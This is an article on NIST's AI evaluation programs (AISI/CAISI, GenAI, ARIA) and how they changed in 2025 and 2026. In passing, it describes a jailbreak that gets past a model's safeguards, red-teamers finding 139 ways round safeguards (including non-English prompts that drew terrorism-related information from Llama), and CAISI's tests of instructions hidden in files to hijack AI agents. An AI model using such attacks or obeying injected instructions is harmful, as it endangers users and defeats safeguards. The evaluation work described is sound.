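A chatbot could be easy to detect and good at its job but still dangerous. For example, a hypothetical travel chatbot runs on a very capable model. In GenAI, it writes summaries in a polished, slightly repetitive style, which the best detectors recognize with an AUC of 0.99. In ARIA, it gives travelers sensible routes and correct opening hours, and its CoRIx score is 2. But when AISI tests the underlying model, the model solves most of the cybersecurity challenges, and a well-known jailbreak gets past its safeguards. Its recognizable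 style offers little protection, because an attack on a computer system works just as well if the code looks machine-written.

Now suppose the company replaces the model with a small, weak one trained on thousands of news reports. Its summaries read like a reporter's, and the detectors' AUC falls to 0.5. It solves none of the challenges in AISI's tests. It also invents ferry times, so its ARIA score gets worse. GenAI's results alone would make the new chatbot look more worrying than the old one, although it could do far less to help an attacker.

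Detection depends largely on style, which a developer can change without changing the model's capabilities. Similarly, if the company made the chatbot check its ferry times against a timetable, its ARIA score might improve a great deal, but AISI's findings about the underlying model would stay the same. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) makes the related point that a system can be excellent at its intended task and still do harm.

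The example is invented, but in the GenAI pilot, GPT-4's summaries were no harder to detect than those of the weaker GPT-3.5. This is modest evidence that more capable models don't always write text that is harder to detect, since it comes from two models by one company and a single writing task.

Results on safeguards are the most likely to carry over between ARIA and AISI, because both had people try to break them. But a red teamer who got the chatbot to plan a drive to Honolulu would have shown only that it could be pushed into making things up. AISI would still have to test whether the same pressure could make it help with a cyberattack, and whether that help would be any good.

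## What changed in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he called his predecessor's AI policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

NIST had started AISI, GenAI and ARIA in response to Biden's order, but it closed none of them when the order was revoked. The plan to make developers report red-teaming results under NIST's guidelines lapsed, so those guidelines became purely voluntary. GenAI and ARIA depended on the order less than AISI did, since ITL had run open evaluations for decades without one. AISI was also more vulnerable to the change of administration because it was new and had "safety" in its name.

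### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *NIST Announcements*, acting NIST director Burkhardt (2025) told the agency's advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside NIST and "regularly collaborate across NIST", including with ITL's AI programs. Officials had said in 2024 that results from GenAI and ARIA would support AISI's work, but Burkhardt promised only collaboration and did not name either program.

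FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* notes that the new name was part of a move away from the word "safety", but the testing changed less. CAISI kept AISI's voluntary agreements with developers and its focus on national security. Many of the tasks on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concern other countries, including evaluating adversaries' AI systems, looking for back doors in them, and guarding against foreign regulation that would burden American companies. AISI's 2023 brief and 2024 plan had both included synthetic content, but none of the tasks on the page concerns it, so detecting it was now more clearly ITL's job.

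One detail in the list of tasks has changed. In June 2025, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, CAISI was to work with ITL and other parts of NIST to help industry develop voluntary standards. On the current page, the wording is "NIST staff" instead. ITL may be doing the same work as before, but the center no longer names it as a partner.

### The unpublished red-teaming report

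In October 2024, an in-person red-teaming exercise followed ARIA's online one, which had enrolled 457 people. The report on the in-person exercise was never published. The organizers picked its red teamers from the online exercise's 30 highest scorers, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The event took place in Arlington, Virginia, during CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran it with a US government partner that the organizers describe as "undisclosed". The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* treats the event as part of ARIA, while the organizers consider it a separate exercise that followed ARIA's pilot.

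The targets included Meta's Llama model, an AI platform from Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The red teamers tried to make them produce harmful output in six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether NIST's profile of generative AI risks, one of the companion documents Biden had ordered, was useful for this kind of testing.

The Decoder reports that testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use. ARIA's pilot had dealt with spoilers and meal plans, so this exercise was much closer to AISI's red teaming.

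One participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group had finished a report, noted that the date was January 2025, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. WIRED covered the story that August. According to The Decoder's summary, several people said the findings stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST staff member said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too. An anonymous participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity, equity and inclusion, and another theory was that the government now cared more about AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

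Nobody has produced documents that prove any of these motives. NIST published ARIA's pilot report in November 2025, ten months into Trump's term, which is evidence that the administration was not suppressing ARIA as a whole. But a report on spoilers and meal plans was probably easier to release than one that exposed weaknesses in commercial products and criticized NIST's own guidance.

### Deepfakes in the AI Action Plan

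The Trump administration gave NIST new tasks in America's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The plan recommends more than 90 actions and names NIST in over 25 of them, according to slides NIST prepared for its advisory committee in March 2026 (NIST, 2026). It calls for NIST to maintain national security evaluations, check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and write guidelines for federal agencies to use when testing AI systems themselves. It also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework.

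For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the plan named Guardians of Forensic Evidence, NIST's deepfake evaluation program, rather than GenAI. NIST was to consider turning Guardians into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark for forensic work. The two main problems NIST saw were that the United States had no standard guidelines for examiners and that people had little trust in existing tools because nobody had benchmarked them properly. NIST planned to form a pilot group of forensic experts, consult specialists at the Secret Service, and release a first kit of tools, data and a benchmark system in September 2026.

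GenAI also tests detectors, and its slide in the same briefing lists deepfakes among its subjects. But the two programs have different users. GenAI lets research teams compare and improve their systems, so even a weak detector is a useful entry. Guardians of Forensic Evidence is for examiners whose conclusions may be used at trial, and NIST wants the program's products to be "courtroom ready". One of the GenAI pilot's measures allowed a false-alarm rate that would be far too high for a court.

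NIST linked GenAI to a more general item in the Action Plan, which calls for supporting the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. It cited the same item for ARIA and CAISI's tests, much as it had grouped the three efforts under Biden's order.

### The division in March 2026

The March briefing divided NIST's AI work among CAISI, ITL and "Enterprise AI", which is NIST's own use of AI. This is close to the chart from 2024, except that ITL appears in place of the AI Innovation Lab. CAISI's stated goal was to lead evaluations of frontier models, American and foreign, and NIST listed four kinds:

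- Capability: automated tests of software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics.
- National security: tests of abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, which CAISI coordinates with other agencies.
- Chinese frontier models: "rapid-fire" evaluations of new releases.
- Agent security: attacks on AI agents.

For the agent tests, CAISI built a copy of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. An attacker can hide instructions in such a file, and an agent that reads it may follow them instead of its user's. CAISI's automated attacker uses evolutionary search, trying many versions of an attack, keeping the ones that work best and varying those again. CAISI measures how hard a model is to exploit by how much searching the attacker needs. In these tests, Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

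CAISI built the system because fixed security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are against attackers who adapt. ARIA's team had a similar complaint about fixed tests of chatbots. CAISI responded by automating the attacker, while ARIA brought in more people.

CAISI has widened the range of models it evaluates. AISI's early tests of Claude and o1 depended on the developers' cooperation, but NIST's list of CAISI's work includes an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek because anyone can download and run an open-weight model. It also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. Without such an agreement, however, CAISI usually has to wait until a model is released, which is too late to warn the developer before release.

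The center also continued to communicate privately with some American developers. Its memoranda allowed it to share results confidentially, and developers waived their terms of service so that its staff could try to break the models' safeguards.

GenAI and ARIA shared a single slide under the heading of ITL's "evaluation-driven research". NIST described GenAI as supporting research and measurement science across text, images, video, code and deepfakes, and ARIA as providing resources for organizations to evaluate their own systems. This was a change of emphasis from 2024, when NIST presented ARIA mainly as a series of tests that NIST would run itself.

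### A consortium with a group for ARIA

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members. Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment accepting the changes. NIST now based the consortium's work on a 2020 law, an order by Trump and the AI Action Plan. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) reports that about 200 more organizations had applied by July.

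The consortium has six task groups:

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use with ARIA |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Gaps and open questions in evaluation science |
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | Early drafts of standards for testing whether a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use |
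| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks in language models |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Sharing ways to measure AI's effects on chemical and biological security |

ARIA benefited most from this arrangement, since no working group had been responsible for ARIA-style tests before. The annotation group addresses a weakness of the pilot, in which calibrated and uncalibrated annotations gave quite different results. But the consortium still has no group for field testing.

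No listed task group is named for GenAI or succeeds the original group on synthetic content. BENGAL has "generative AI" in its name, but it works with IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, to make language models more dependable for intelligence analysts. It also covers misinformation, a term that the Action Plan recommends removing from the Risk Management Framework. The chemical and biological group, which NIST restarted from the old consortium, fits CAISI's interests best.

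### GenAI and ARIA after their pilots

GenAI moved from news summaries to code. In July 2025, NIST published a plan for a pilot to evaluate AI-written unit tests for elementary Python code. Unit tests are short programs that check whether a piece of code works. The pilot was designed to measure how well AI does a job, so it was closer to CAISI's tests of software engineering than to the detection of AI-made text. Progress may have been slow, since Schlenoff still listed the code challenge among GenAI's upcoming work a year later.

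In October 2026, NIST listed two GenAI challenges as ongoing, one on text and one on image watermarks, with image and audio challenges to follow. The text challenge tests whether AI writing is believable as well as whether it can pass as human, as NIST had planned from the start. It also has a new kind of participant, the prompter, who writes the instructions for a model. Neither challenge was fully under way, because NIST had not yet opened practice submissions for the believability test or published the evaluation plan for watermarks.

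The watermark challenge will test both embedding hidden signals and detecting them. In 2024, AISI's consortium, not GenAI, was responsible for watermarking. GenAI has therefore taken over part of the synthetic content work that the renamed consortium and CAISI no longer list.

The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which NIST dates to September 18, 2026, followed ARIA's pilot report and sets out the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation. Przybocki, the ITL division chief who had advised GenAI, is one of its seven authors. Reva Schwartz, who had led ARIA at its launch, is not an author, and by October 2025 she was working at a private company, Civitaas Insights. Przybocki told GovCIO Media that future versions of ARIA would let agencies and industries adjust the robustness scores to the risk they could accept. It makes sense for ARIA to teach its method, since an organization could hardly make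 that adjustment with scores from a one-size-fits-all contest.

Other NIST projects now do related work. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for designing tests of almost any AI system, including its real-world effects. In July 2026, another NIST division started a program for testing models in a closed-off environment. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026).

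### Why NIST now writes "super intelligence"

NIST's web pages now use "super intelligence", or SI, in many places instead of AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump's order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) told federal agencies to make this change. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. When NIST calls GenAI a "super intelligence" testing program, it means the same program as before.

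CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. GenAI kept its name, but its page now defines the term as "generative super intelligence". NIST says on ITL's page that it is still updating its communications, and the old and new terms both appear there.

### Looking for the promised results

The numbers on NIST's AI reports roughly follow the division of work. GenAI's pilot report is NIST AI 700-1 and ARIA's is 700-2, while CAISI's guidance is in the 800 series. If an 800-series publication cited one of the pilot reports, that would be good evidence that ITL's results had reached CAISI, as officials promised in 2024. The dates allow this only for the later guidance:

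| Guidance | Subject | Date | Could it cite the pilot reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800-1 | Misuse of dual-use models | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 | No, it came before both |
| 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft open for comment until March 31, 2026 | Yes |
| 800-3 | Statistics for evaluations | By March 2026 | Yes |
| 800-4 | Monitoring AI after deployment | By March 2026 | Yes |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Draft in November 2026 | Yes |

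In its March briefing, NIST listed 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 as CAISI's guidelines and put GenAI and ARIA under research, without suggesting that CAISI had drawn on either program. This is weak evidence, since slides rarely discuss references, and a report can cite another without making much use of it.

The subjects of these documents suggest where ARIA's work could be useful. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces 800-2, which covers a kind of testing whose limits ARIA was meant to make up for. ARIA is closer to 800-4, which NIST based on practitioner workshops and a literature review. NIST's 800-3 could in turn help ARIA and GenAI. It urges evaluators to use an explicit statistical model when analyzing results, and neither ARIA's robustness scores nor GenAI's published results included estimates of uncertainty.

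NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced CAISI's newest draft, which may be the best opportunity to connect CAISI's work with ARIA's. Uplift is how much AI improves what people can do. Measuring it usually means recruiting people and watching them work, as ARIA does in its field tests. The draft was announced two months after ARIA's planning manual came out. CAISI is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027.

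The draft's number, SP 2400-801, comes from a new series that seems to be replacing the "NIST AI" numbers. NIST's report on attacks against machine learning was AI 100-2 in March 2025, but its new draft appears as SP 2400-102 in the November bulletin (NIST, 2026). Anyone tracing citations between the programs will need to search for both styles of number.

CAISI and ITL have worked together more visibly on AI agents. According to Schlenoff, both take part in the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026 and covers agents' security and their ability to work with one another. This supports Burkhardt's statement that the center would collaborate with ITL. Schlenoff does not mention GenAI or ARIA when describing the initiative.
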